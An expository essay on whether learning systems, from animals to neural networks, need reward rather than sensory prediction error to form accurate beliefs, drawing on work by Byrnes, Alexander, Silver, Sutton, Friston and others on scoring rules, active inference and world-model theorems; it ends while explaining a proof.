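# Do learning systems need reward and punishment to form accurate beliefs?

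## Two kinds of error signal, and three ways reward might be needed

Someone who touches a hot pan gets two signals they can learn from. The pan feels much hotter than they expected, and it hurts. The difference between what a learner predicted it would sense and what it sensed is a *sensory prediction error*. The pain acts as punishment, or negative *reward*, where reward is a single number for how good or bad an outcome was. Both signals can change what the person believes about pans. Psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and machine learning all bear on whether a learner needs pain, or something with the same function, to form accurate beliefs, because the question applies to rats, children and computer programs.

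The disagreement is about a century old. Edward Thorndike held that reinforcement strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman held that animals have a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and use it to plan. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, call this one of the most critical divisions in early animal psychology, and say it has since given way to a compromise, with evidence, at least in rats, that both mechanisms exist. There are still two research traditions, which Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami (2026), in *Where learning paths meet*, describe as the study of learning "what to do" and of learning "how the world is structured".

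### The two errors written out

For reward, the simplest formula subtracts what the learner expected from what it got:

reward prediction error = R − V

The error is R − V, where R is the reward that arrived and V is the reward the learner expected. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, a study of how people learn which cues precede food, uses this error to correct the expectation by adding a fraction α of it to V, where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a burn counts as −10, the person expected nothing (V = 0), and α is 0.3. The first burn gives an error of −10 and moves V to −3. The second gives an error of −7 and moves V to −5.1. After enough burns, V is close to −10 and the error is close to zero, so further burns barely change the expectation, although they hurt as much as ever and are still punishment.

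Many tasks have several steps, and the reward comes only at the end. For these Gläscher and colleagues use a longer version:

reward prediction error = r(s′) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The current situation and action are s and a, the next ones are s′ and a′, r is the reward received on reaching s′, and Q is the total future reward the learner expects from taking an action in a situation. The factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The extra term lets a burn at the end of a sequence lower the value of the reach that led to it, though the result is still a single number however long the sequence is.

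The sensory error has one entry for each thing the learner senses:

sensory prediction error = (o₁ − ô₁, o₂ − ô₂, …, oₙ − ôₙ)

Each o is something the learner sensed, and each ô is the learner's prediction of it. If the metal is 40 degrees hotter than expected, exactly as hard as expected, and sizzling 5 decibels more quietly, the list of errors is (+40, 0, −5). Each entry has a size and a direction and belongs to a particular prediction. The reward error of −10 also has a size and a direction, but it doesn't identify which prediction was wrong, since it would be the same if a sharp edge had cut the hand. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes compares the two to a teacher's comments on an essay. An error list is like "That essay was bad; next time try using shorter paragraphs", while a reward is like "That essay was bad". A student can still improve from the second comment alone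 by changing one thing at a time and watching the grade, but this takes many essays.

One common formula seems to spoil this contrast. Gläscher and colleagues modelled people moving through a small tree of situations, each marked by a picture, and defined the learner's error about where it would land as

state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

where T is the probability the learner had given to the situation that in fact followed. This is also one number, and it is never negative, a point on which *Reinforcement learning with associative or discriminative generalization across states and actions* contrasts it with the signed reward error. The list reappears in the update. Say the person gave one third each to the pan being cold, warm or hot, and it was hot. The error is 2/3. With a learning rate of 0.3, the probability of "hot" rises by 0.2, to about 0.53. The rule then multiplies each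 of the other two probabilities by 0.7, which brings them down to about 0.23 so that the total stays at one. The full correction is therefore (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2), one signed change for each possibility.

The two errors often differ in their number of entries, but this difference doesn't define them. A thermometer that predicts only temperature has a sensory error with one entry. A learner could also include pain among the things it predicts, like the sizzle, and would then learn from pain as it does from heat. Pain acts as reward only when it makes the learner repeat or avoid what led to it. Dopamine activity doesn't settle which error is which either. Many neuroscientists read the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain as a reward prediction error, but Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues note in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that these neurons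 also respond when predictions about value-neutral sensory information fail. An experiment that blocks dopamine may therefore remove sensory error signals as well as reward.

### What a training procedure reduces

In machine learning, a *loss* is the quantity that a training procedure reduces. For a program that guesses pan temperatures, it could be the square of the miss, so a 40-degree miss would give a loss of 1,600. The *gradient* describes how the loss would change with a small increase in each internal setting, and training adjusts the settings in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If the guess was too low, training raises it, and raises it more the larger the miss. With a squared loss, the change that reduces the loss for each prediction is proportional to its entry in the error list (twice that entry), so a sensory error converts directly into instructions for improvement.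 A reward usually can't be converted this way, so the learner has to try actions and estimate from the results which changes would have increased the reward.

*Self-supervised learning* is training in which the right answers come from the data themselves, as when a program guesses the next word of a text and then checks its guess against the actual word. Brains may often learn this way too. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told Quanta Magazine (2022) that he had no doubt 90% of what the brain does is self-supervised learning, such as predicting where a moving object will be next. That figure is his expert judgement, and no one has measured it. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, as when a kitchen robot that loses ten points per burn reaches for bare handles less often. A *world model* is the part of a learner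 that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the learner's own actions. It might predict, for example, that a pan left on the flame will burn a bare hand and that a cloth will prevent the burn.

Ferrari and colleagues explain that in "model-based" reinforcement learning, the learner uses reward errors and also builds a world model from errors about situations. "Model-free" reinforcement learning uses reward errors alone. So a system trained by reinforcement learning that knows a great deal about its surroundings may have learned it from errors about situations rather than from reward.

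Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, show how much the two signals can differ in volume. In the first stage of training, they receive a loss for every token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes it, they often get a single success-or-failure mark at the end of an answer that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a post about more efficient ways to retrain such models, estimates that when answers are thousands of tokens long, reward training absorbs roughly 1,000 times less information per token. Its example uses about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives 320,000 bits for the whole run at one bit per attempt. That total is an upper limit, because a pass-or-fail mark carries a full bit only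 when success and failure are equally likely. The estimate measures only the quantity of information, and a few relevant bits can be more useful than many irrelevant ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* starts from the puzzle that reward training works even though it provides so little information.

Nearly every learning rule reduces some loss, even if nobody wrote it down. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lists "loss", "cost" and "reward" as names for the training signal. Ferrari and colleagues describe some models that learn without computing any explicit error. In one type, the learner strengthens its memory of things that often occur together and lets the rest fade. They add that these models differ from error-computing ones in mechanism but not necessarily in mathematics, so an outside observer might still describe such a learner as reducing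 prediction error.

To find out whether all learning runs on reward, we need to ask whether the loss measures wrong predictions, missed reward, or some mixture. Counting any falling loss as reward because it is "good" would make the answer true by definition and leave nothing to investigate. One way to tell what the loss measures is to imagine changing how good the outcome was while keeping everything else the learner senses the same. If a drug took away the pain from the hot pan but not the sense of heat, the temperature prediction would still be off by 40 degrees and the squared loss would still be 1,600, but the reward error would be gone.

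### What counts as an accurate belief

The most obvious standard for accuracy is correct prediction. If a person believes the pan is hot and it is, the belief was accurate. But most beliefs come in degrees, and a single outcome can't show whether "70% likely to be hot" was right. The standard for these beliefs is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is true. About seven in ten of the pans someone calls 70% likely to be hot should be hot.

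Calibration alone is not enough. If three in ten pans in a kitchen are hot, someone who gives every pan a 30% chance of being hot is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a hot pan from a cold one. Proper scoring rules penalize both poor calibration and this failure to discriminate. They score probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

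A learner can do well on both counts and still be wrong about actions it has not yet tried. For example, a cook who has only ever lifted pans with a thick cloth has found the prediction "lifting this pan will not burn me" true every time. If the cook concludes that the pan is harmless, that belief fits all the evidence so far but fails the first time the cook lifts the hot pan without the cloth. Accuracy here means correctly predicting what would happen if the learner acted differently. Passive observation may not be enough for this, because the same observations can fit several accounts of what causes what.

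Successful action is weaker evidence of accurate beliefs than it seems. Gläscher and colleagues point out that a model-free learner doesn't explicitly estimate which situations lead to which others. It may reliably avoid the pan without representing heat. Even a learner with a world model may predict the right expected rewards for certain plans while the model's other predictions are wrong, a property called value equivalence.

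### Teaching, directing and selecting

Reward might contribute to accurate beliefs in any of three ways. One is *teaching*, in which reward sets what the learner believes. When someone touches a hot pan, for example, the pain itself would supply the content "this pan is hot". This is the strongest claim for reward, but someone might doubt it because the felt heat already carries that content, and in more detail.

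In *directing*, reward guides what the learner observes and how fast it learns. After a burn, a person may hold a hand above the next pan before gripping it, and may remember one burn better than a hundred uneventful touches. The resulting belief still depends on the heat the person feels. Byrnes, who doubted that reward directly trains low-level perception, later described its role as "a step removed" in comments on his post. In his account, reward steers the eyes and attention, while the sensory areas still learn by prediction but learn faster about whatever has attention. Directing can also make beliefs less accurate, because someone who never touches a stove again after one burn won't find out that most stoves are cold most of the time.

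*Selecting* concerns which distinctions the learner keeps. A cook remembers which handles get hot and forgets the scratches on the base. Ferrari and colleagues argue that a learner could in principle pick up countless regularities, but that doing so indiscriminately would be inefficient, so goals must determine what is worth learning and retaining. This is a good argument that any learner with limited memory needs some form of selection. It is a weaker argument for reward in particular, because a designer could fix the priorities in advance, or the learner could simply keep whatever predicts most. In the same review, Ferrari and colleagues also warn that reward-driven exploration can bias a learner toward features that matter for the task and leave out structure that is not immediately useful.

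For each job, reward might be necessary, helpful or sufficient. Reward is *necessary* if no learner could reach accurate beliefs unless reward did that job, so one clear case of a learner that manages without it refutes the claim. It is *helpful* if learners reach accurate beliefs sooner with it, or with fewer observations or less memory. It is *sufficient* if reward alone would lead them to accurate beliefs. An experiment in which animals learn a maze faster for food is evidence that reward is helpful, but it doesn't show whether reward is necessary. In the case of the pan, a thermometer reading can replace the burn, so the burn is not necessary for knowing the temperature. The burn may well help by making the person check next time. It is not sufficient, because pain alone doesn't distinguish hot metal from a sharp edge.

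### Valence as a function, and the question of feeling

*Valence* is the good-or-bad sign of a signal that makes a learner repeat or avoid what led to it. The word here describes what the signal does, so a program that loses points for burns has a negatively valenced signal whether or not it feels anything. The signs in a sensory error list show only the direction of the error. An entry of +40 means "hotter than predicted", which is unwelcome when touching a pan handle and welcome when getting into a bath that the bather feared would be cold, but the correction to the temperature prediction is the same in both cases.

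*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) rejects this separation of function from feeling. Berg argues that learning needs an error's sign, toward the goal or away from it, as well as its size, and that this signed evaluation is the same thing as felt valence, much as heat turned out to be molecular motion. On this account, a thermostat has no feelings because it evaluates without learning, but a neural network in training would have them, since training computes a signed error for each of its settings.

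Berg's argument is weakest where it moves from signed errors to feeling. A program that predicts temperatures has signed errors, but the sign only indicates whether a prediction was too hot or too cold. The errors are good or bad only if we treat correct prediction as the program's goal, and then every loss is an evaluation by definition. Berg's empirical support comes from human and animal brains. In one study Berg cites, expecting relief doubled a painkiller's benefit and expecting the opposite abolished it, with the dose and the painful heat held fixed. Such findings show that evaluation and feeling are closely linked in creatures already known to feel, but they can't show that the link holds in a machine. The tests Berg proposes for AI systems rely partly on the systems' self-reports. Existing evidence does not show whether any machine feels anything.

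## The arguments from principle

Pleasant beliefs and true beliefs often differ, which is a reason to doubt that reward could teach a learner what to believe. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a visual system that is rewarded whenever it sees a beautiful ocean view. Learning would push the system to interpret whatever was in front of it as an ocean view, because the reward depends on the interpretation and learning can change the interpretation. Byrnes calls this wishful thinking. A system that learns by prediction doesn't have this problem. If it predicts waves and then sees a car park, it has an error to correct, however pleasant the waves were.

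Scott Alexander argues in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that learning from pleasure and pain improves the "basically behavioral" regions of the brain but would damage the "basically epistemic" ones. If a lion mauls someone who visits Lion Country, reinforcement learning makes their brain less likely to plan another visit, as it should. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, so a visual cortex trained the same way would learn to stop recognising lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander admits that the boundary between the two kinds of region is fuzzy. Turning the head to check on a yellowish blob is a movement, but its purpose is to find something out, and a learner punished by bad news may stop looking. He suspects that human motivated reasoning arises because reward can partly reshape the brain machinery used for thinking.

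Byrnes first claimed that reinforcement learning should not be involved in sensory processing. He later narrowed this to "directly involved", and then limited the claim to "low-level" sensory processing. The last change excludes the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. One reader had objected that the risk of wishful thinking is a strong argument against reward as the *only* teacher of perception, but a weaker one against reward having any part in it. The reader gave the example of nurses who had learned to see infections in premature babies, sometimes before laboratory tests turned positive.

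Byrnes conceded that reward shapes this kind of expertise indirectly, through attention and the learning rate, so that the sensory areas get better at recognising useful patterns than useless ones. He thinks the brain chemical acetylcholine sets the learning rate, and he reads the evidence as showing that it rises after both reward and punishment. A signal that rises after both can only make the visual system learn more from what it is seeing, because it doesn't distinguish pleasant percepts from unpleasant ones.

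### The lion in numbers

Byrnes and Alexander both imagine a reward for the percept itself, but an animal's rewards also depend on what it does next. Suppose a learner reports either "lion" or "no lion". If it reports a lion, it flees, which always works and always carries a penalty of 1. If it reports no lion, it stays, and the penalty is 100 if a lion is there and 0 otherwise. When the chance of a lion is p, the average penalty is 1 for fleeing and 100p for staying, so the learner does best to report "lion" whenever p is above 1%.

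| Chance of a lion | Average cost of "lion" | Average cost of "no lion" | Cheaper report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | "no lion" |
| 2% | 1 | 2 | "lion" |
| 90% | 1 | 90 | "lion" |

This learner errs by reporting lions that aren't there, not by ignoring real ones. When it raises the alarm at a 2% chance, 98 out of 100 alarms are false. The reward has taught it one threshold for raising the alarm, so it gives the same report at 2% as at 90%, and someone who heard only the report couldn't tell whether a lion was unlikely or very likely.

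Alexander's prediction comes true if the penalty for a miss never reaches the learner. Then saying "lion" carries a penalty of 1 and saying "no lion" carries none, so the learner never says "lion", even when the probability of a lion is 99%. This can easily happen, because an animal that dies learns nothing from its mistake. Evolution can still respond, since animals that miss lions leave fewer offspring. Delay has a similar effect. If the learner weights each step at 0.9 times the one before it, a loss of 100 that arrives 20 steps later counts as about 12, and the threshold for saying "lion" rises from 1% to about 8%. If the loss arrives 44 steps later, it counts as less than 1 and the learner never says "lion".

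Several readers replied to Alexander that a learner that maximises total reward will accept a bad day to avoid a fatal one. He collected their comments in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* and answered with a thought experiment about an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin daily and never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red arrow feels bad, and nothing later punishes the investor for misreading one. If reward trained vision, he asked, why doesn't the investor start to see green arrows on red days? He allowed that reward might still shape the broad principles of vision, in which case misperceiving the arrow would disrupt too much else. The example is good evidence that reward doesn't directly train each percept, but weak evidence about more gradual or general effects.

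A commenter called Fox raised a more technical objection. Reinforcement learning compares actions *given the current situation*, and if a lion is present, running is better than staying. When the situation is uncertain, the learner should, in theory, act on its probabilities, provided it has updated them correctly from the evidence. Fox infers that reward could in principle train a visual cortex to recognise lions. The calculation partly supports this, since the learner must be able to tell a 0.5% chance of a lion from a 2% chance, but it gains nothing by telling 2% from 90%.

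The same numbers apply to the decision to look. Suppose the chance of a lion is 5%, and a glance carries a penalty of 0.1 and reveals whether a lion is there. Fleeing without looking carries a penalty of 1. Looking first carries an expected penalty of 0.15, which is 0.1 for the glance plus a 5% chance of having to flee, so a learner that is fully penalized for a miss will look. If the learner is never penalized for a miss, staying put without looking carries no penalty, and it never looks. Reward can therefore encourage or suppress inquiry, depending on which consequences it includes.

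### Rewarding accuracy itself

A reward can also measure accuracy directly. Suppose the learner states a probability q that a lion is there, and its score is ln q if there is a lion and ln(1−q) if there isn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

p ln q + (1−p) ln(1−q)

To find the best q, take the slope of this expression with respect to q and set it to zero:

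p/q − (1−p)/(1−q) = 0

Multiplying out gives p(1−q) = q(1−p), so q = p. For any p between 0 and 1, the slope falls steadily as q rises, so this point is the maximum. The learner gets its best expected score by stating the true chance or, if it doesn't know that, the chance it believes. This makes the logarithmic score a proper scoring rule. At a true chance of 2%, a learner that says 2% expects a score of about −0.10, and one that says 90% expects about −2.26. Unlike the threshold reporter, this learner has a reason to separate those two cases.

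Not every reward for being right has this property. A simpler scheme would reward the learner with the probability it gave to whatever happened, which is q if there is a lion and 1−q if there isn't. The expected reward is pq + (1−p)(1−q), which is linear in q and increases with q whenever p is above one half. A learner that believes a lion is 70% likely therefore does best to say 100%, so the scheme teaches overconfidence even if its designer meant to teach accuracy.

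Practical rewards can sometimes have the same effect as a proper scoring rule, even though nobody scores the forecasts. Suppose the loss from fleeing varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The learner settles on q before it finds out the day's loss, then flees if that loss is below 100q. Fleeing adds 50q² to the average loss, and lions that arrive on other days add 100p(1−q). The total has slope 100q − 100p, so it is smallest when q = p. The learner therefore needs the probability itself, whereas with a fixed loss from fleeing it only needed to know whether the probability was above a threshold. This makes Fox's objection much stronger for an animal that faces many different decisions than for one that faces the same decision repeatedly.

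A comment that Alexander quotes about the inferotemporal cortex also concerns what the reward measures. As the commenter understands it, this region is rewarded when "something scary or exciting is happening", whether or not life is going well. Spotting a lion would then be very rewarding for that region. If this is right, the brain uses reward in perception and avoids wishful thinking because the reward measures importance instead of pleasantness.

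The wishful-thinking argument rules out rewards given for a percept regardless of the facts, but it doesn't rule out learning from reward. However, a reward for accuracy is based on comparing a forecast with what happened. For example, the logarithmic score for a forecast that a lion is present would be the same whether the lion was dangerous or tame. If the learner receives this score as a number to increase, the score has valence in the functional sense, but the information in it is about prediction error.

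### How much one number can teach

Another argument for learning by prediction is that observed outcomes can carry more information than rewards. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. If it then sees all 1,000 outcomes, it can immediately identify every wrong prediction. If it is told only "better" or "worse" after each new set of guesses, it needs at least 1,000 verdicts to be sure of finding the right answers, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns and each verdict carries at most one bit. If it is told how many guesses were correct, each count carries just under 10 bits, so it still needs more than 100 rounds.

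Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has also proposed a design for machines that learn mainly by prediction, illustrates the imbalance with a cake. Learning to predict the data is the bulk of the cake, learning from labels that people supply is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The comparison concerns the amount of information each method provides, which affects how fast a learner can improve. With enough attempts, a learner could still get all 1,000 answers right from reward alone. The information argument implies only that learning detailed beliefs this way takes many attempts, and more of them the more things the learner has to get right.

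### The claim that reward is enough

Four researchers at the AI company DeepMind make the best-known case on the other side. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence, including knowledge and perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, to maximise its food, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. In a world as complicated as ours, even maximising a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected would eventually require understanding waves and tides. The researchers expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities, because the abilities come from the complexity of the environment.

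"Reward Is Enough" argues that, in perception, reward captures things that a count of correct labels leaves out. An animal that mistakes a crocodile for a log faces a different danger if it is swimming than if it is walking. Turning the head to check for a predator takes energy and time. The world also contains far more to learn than any brain can hold, so an animal in the Arctic should learn about ice and polar bears, and one in Africa about savannah and lions. These arguments support using reward to direct attention and select what to learn, but they leave open how an animal learns what a polar bear looks like.

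The best example of learning from reward in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. In Go, its reward was zero until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned new opening sequences, unusual shapes and a habit of playing safe when ahead. The example shows that a system can develop detailed skills from a sparse reward. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, since Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a player can have excellent judgement about moves without any stated beliefs to check.

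Silver and colleagues hypothesise that anything that maximises reward well in a rich environment will have these abilities, and they allow for "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They also make a bolder conjecture, that learning by trial and error will in practice produce such agents. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they note that people can construct environments in which the learning fails.

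TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert that known solutions are consistent with it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism of the hypothesis is fair, since almost any useful ability can be described as serving some reward. The conjecture is easier to test, because one can train an agent with reward in a rich environment and see whether it develops the abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing reward as a single number. Separate rewards for food, warmth and safety would give a learner more information, but each would still measure how well things went without identifying which prediction was wrong.

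Silver and colleagues ask whether the reward signal is "too impoverished", and concede that an effective agent may also use other signals from its experience. It can learn which features of its observations go with future reward, or it can predict the observations themselves and use those predictions to plan. In the second case, it learns from sensory prediction errors. They object that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions and so can't be enough for "goal-oriented intelligence". That may well be true, but prediction could still be enough for accurate beliefs. They also point out that a learner may almost never encounter the data it needs unless it looks for them, which is a reason for it to act, and possibly for reward to guide its actions.

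### Sutton on goals and ground truth

Richard Sutton, one of the four, has argued more strongly for goals. He is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what is missing from large language models. Sutton replied that they have no goal, and that without one there is no right thing to say and so no *ground truth*, meaning no fact against which the system could check itself. He added that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there can be no prior knowledge where there is no truth. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so the learner can always check whether it acted correctly.

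Sutton doesn't apply this to all knowledge, which would make reward necessary for belief. He describes modelling the world as "an even simpler case", in which the learner predicts what will happen and then observes the ground truth. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information to teach everything a person picks up in a new job, Sutton answered, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He divides an agent into a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component and a model of what follows from what. He says the model is "not learned from reward" but from everything the agent senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of what it has to predict.

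Sutton therefore objects to language models mainly because of what they predict. He thinks they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what the world will do, and that nothing in a conversation surprises them in a way that changes them. Patel objected that their training consists of predicting the next word and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Both have a point, but about different stages. During training on text, the next word comes from outside the model, and a wrong prediction changes the model's settings. When the model writes its own text, the next word is its action, and ordinary use doesn't change its settings.

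In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that imitating text is "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. This description obscures the fact that the text gives the model the correct word, while a reward for a wrong guess would rule out only that guess and leave tens of thousands of other candidates. Patel also suggested that imitation can help a model learn better from ground truth later, which doesn't depend on whether imitation is a form of RL.

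Sutton would also give an agent some reward for increasing its understanding of its environment. This reward is intrinsic, meaning that it is computed from the agent's own state. It would affect where the agent looks and what it tries, but the agent would still learn the answers from what it observes.

### Active inference and the dark room

Karl Friston and his collaborators reject the premise that reward is a separate quantity. In their theory, active inference, an agent does one thing, which is to keep its *surprise* low. Surprise is a technical term for −ln P(s|m), where P(s|m) is the probability that the agent's model m gives to the sensation s. The agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, so it reduces a quantity that it can calculate and that is never smaller than the surprise:

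free energy = surprise + mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the beliefs given by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. In perception, the agent reduces the mismatch by revising its beliefs. It can also act to bring about the sensations it expects.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tested the idea by simulating a standard problem. A car must park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. They first added forces to the landscape that carried the car to the parking spot. For 16 trials, the agent could not act, but it learned how the car moved in this landscape while random pushes moved the car around. They then removed the extra forces, switched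 off further learning and let the agent act. It backed up the opposite slope, drove up the hill to the parking spot and stayed there. Friston and colleagues write that they did not need "the notion of reward, value or utility".

The passive trials are a small, clean example of learning without reward. The agent's estimates roughly converged on the forces in the controlled landscape, although the researchers had given it equations of the right form and it only had to estimate the numbers. The researchers set the goal by choosing extra forces that would make the car end up where they wanted it, and they acknowledge that those settings encode an implicit cost function.

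In the second stage, the agent reached its goal with mistaken beliefs about the forces acting on it. It still expected the landscape to carry it to the parking spot, which was no longer true, and it used its engine to produce the movement it expected. When the researchers added a strong simulated wind, the car still parked successfully because the agent's actions cancelled the wind. The researchers reported that the agent didn't perceive the wind at all.

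Friston, Adams and Montague later related active inference to reward explicitly. Their 2012 paper, *What is value*, shows that a cost function can be built into the agent's prior beliefs, so that the agent expects to do whatever keeps costs low. One way to translate reward into belief is to treat an outcome's reward as the logarithm of how strongly the agent expects it. If a safe grip on a pan is worth 0 and a burn −10, the agent's model makes the safe grip e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the burn, and the agent acts to bring about the likelier outcome. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) finds that under certain assumptions active inference arrives at the same policy as a standard form of reinforcement learning. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent solves the car problem without learning any values, but someone must first give it a cost function.

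The oldest objection to the theory that agents minimize surprise is that such an agent should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Proper scoring rules raise the same problem if forecasters may choose what to forecast. An honest forecast earns an expected logarithmic score of −0.69 for a fair coin and −0.06 for an event with a 99% chance, so forecasters do best by choosing predictable events. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. If the model gives darkness a probability of 99%, a dark room produces a surprise of 0.01. If the model gives it 1%, the surprise is 4.6 and the agent leaves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formalizes this by distinguishing H[S], the average unpredictability of the sensations alone, from H[S|m], the average surprise given a model. It also describes some expectations as inborn, such as those behind an aversion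 to dehydration.

Thornton, Friston and Clark present their arguments as a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The information theorist poses a dilemma for the theory that agents act to avoid surprise. If the agent has no particular expectations, it should go and sit in a dark room. If the theory may give it any expectations, then whatever it does will count as avoiding surprise, and the theory becomes true by definition. The physicist accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit are defined as those that survive. He also points out that a dark room is home to cave-dwelling animals. The philosopher worries that the story is "a little bit too accommodating". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, and a 2026 review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*,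 replies again that surprise is always relative to a model.

The reply explains why the agent would leave the dark room, but only if evidence can't change some of the agent's expectations. An agent that freely revised its model would come to expect the dark, and its surprise would fall from 4.6 toward zero while it died of thirst. To keep the agent seeking water, an inborn expectation of being well hydrated has to stay fixed no matter how often the agent feels thirsty. Thirst then has valence in the functional sense, so active inference keeps the function of reward without a separate reward channel.

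*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a 2018 paper that works within the theory, makes the same distinction. An agent without preferences reaches its lowest free energy when its beliefs fit the causes of its sensations, but if the agent has preferences, the lowest point also depends on what it prefers.

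## What theorems say a successful agent must know

Another approach is to ask what an agent must know to reliably achieve its goals, however it learned to do so. If success requires accurate beliefs, then training that makes agents successful must also make their beliefs accurate, which would support the hypothesis that reward is enough. Several theorems establish what a successful agent must know, which depends heavily on its goals.

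### Value equivalence

A planning agent uses its world model to calculate the value of each plan, and an inaccurate model can still give the correct value. Suppose that opening a door leads to a warm room or a cold room with even odds, and that each room is worth 5. Opening the door is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. A model that always predicts the warm room also gives 5. Any probability p of a warm room gives 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5, so the agent can't find the mistake by checking this value. Now add a second goal, for which the warm room is worth 10 and the cold room 0. The model that always predicts the warm room gives 10, but the true value is still 5. A model gives the correct value for this goal only if 10p = 5, so p must be 0.5.

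Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. They start from the standard one-step calculation of what a plan, or policy, is worth in situation s:

value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and the function v assigns a number to each situation s′ the agent might reach. The average covers the actions the policy might choose and the situations that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

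Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. If the agent can represent the true model, that model always stays in the set, and with enough policies and functions it is the only one left. If the agent can't represent the true model, it eventually has no acceptable model. Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast the set shrinks. In a world with 10 situations and 4 actions, a model of how actions change the situation has 360 free numbers. With m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different functions, at most 10 × (40 − mk) of them remain free. That limit is 200 with four policies and five functions, and zero with four policies and ten functions. With a single policy it never falls below 300, because one policy can't reveal what all the other actions would do.

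The last errors disappear only because the functions can be anything, including one that assigns 1 to the warm room and 0 to the cold one. The expected value of that function is the probability of the warm room. Requiring a learner to get such values right therefore tests its predictions one fact at a time, even if the test has the form of a reward.

Real agents usually have one reward, and they need the long-run values that follow from it, not the values of arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that many different models can give the right long-run values for that reward under every possible policy. If the pictures on the wall never affect the reward, for example, a model can predict anything about them. A plan that is best according to any of these models is also best in the real world. The paper connects this result to MuZero, a DeepMind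 program that learns its own model for planning. An agent can therefore succeed perfectly at one reward while holding false beliefs about everything that doesn't affect it.

Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a model with limited capacity shouldn't waste it on wall pictures. They prove that choosing the limited model that best predicts events can mean missing one that would have given exactly the right values. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a paper on designing agents for many tasks, likewise holds that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose. Both papers support a role for reward in selecting what a model keeps.

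### From success to a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal description of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal description of it. Each goal in the proof is a sequence of steps, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The setup contains no reward function. The agent receives a goal and either achieves it or doesn't.

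The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has finitely many situations and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. The agent sees the current situation completely and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent, which means that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent, an observer can calculate the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with

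error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent presses a blue or red button, then pulls the lever ten times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, blue has a 35% chance of success and red has 65%, so a perfect agent presses red. When r is 7, blue has a 62% chance, so it presses blue. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

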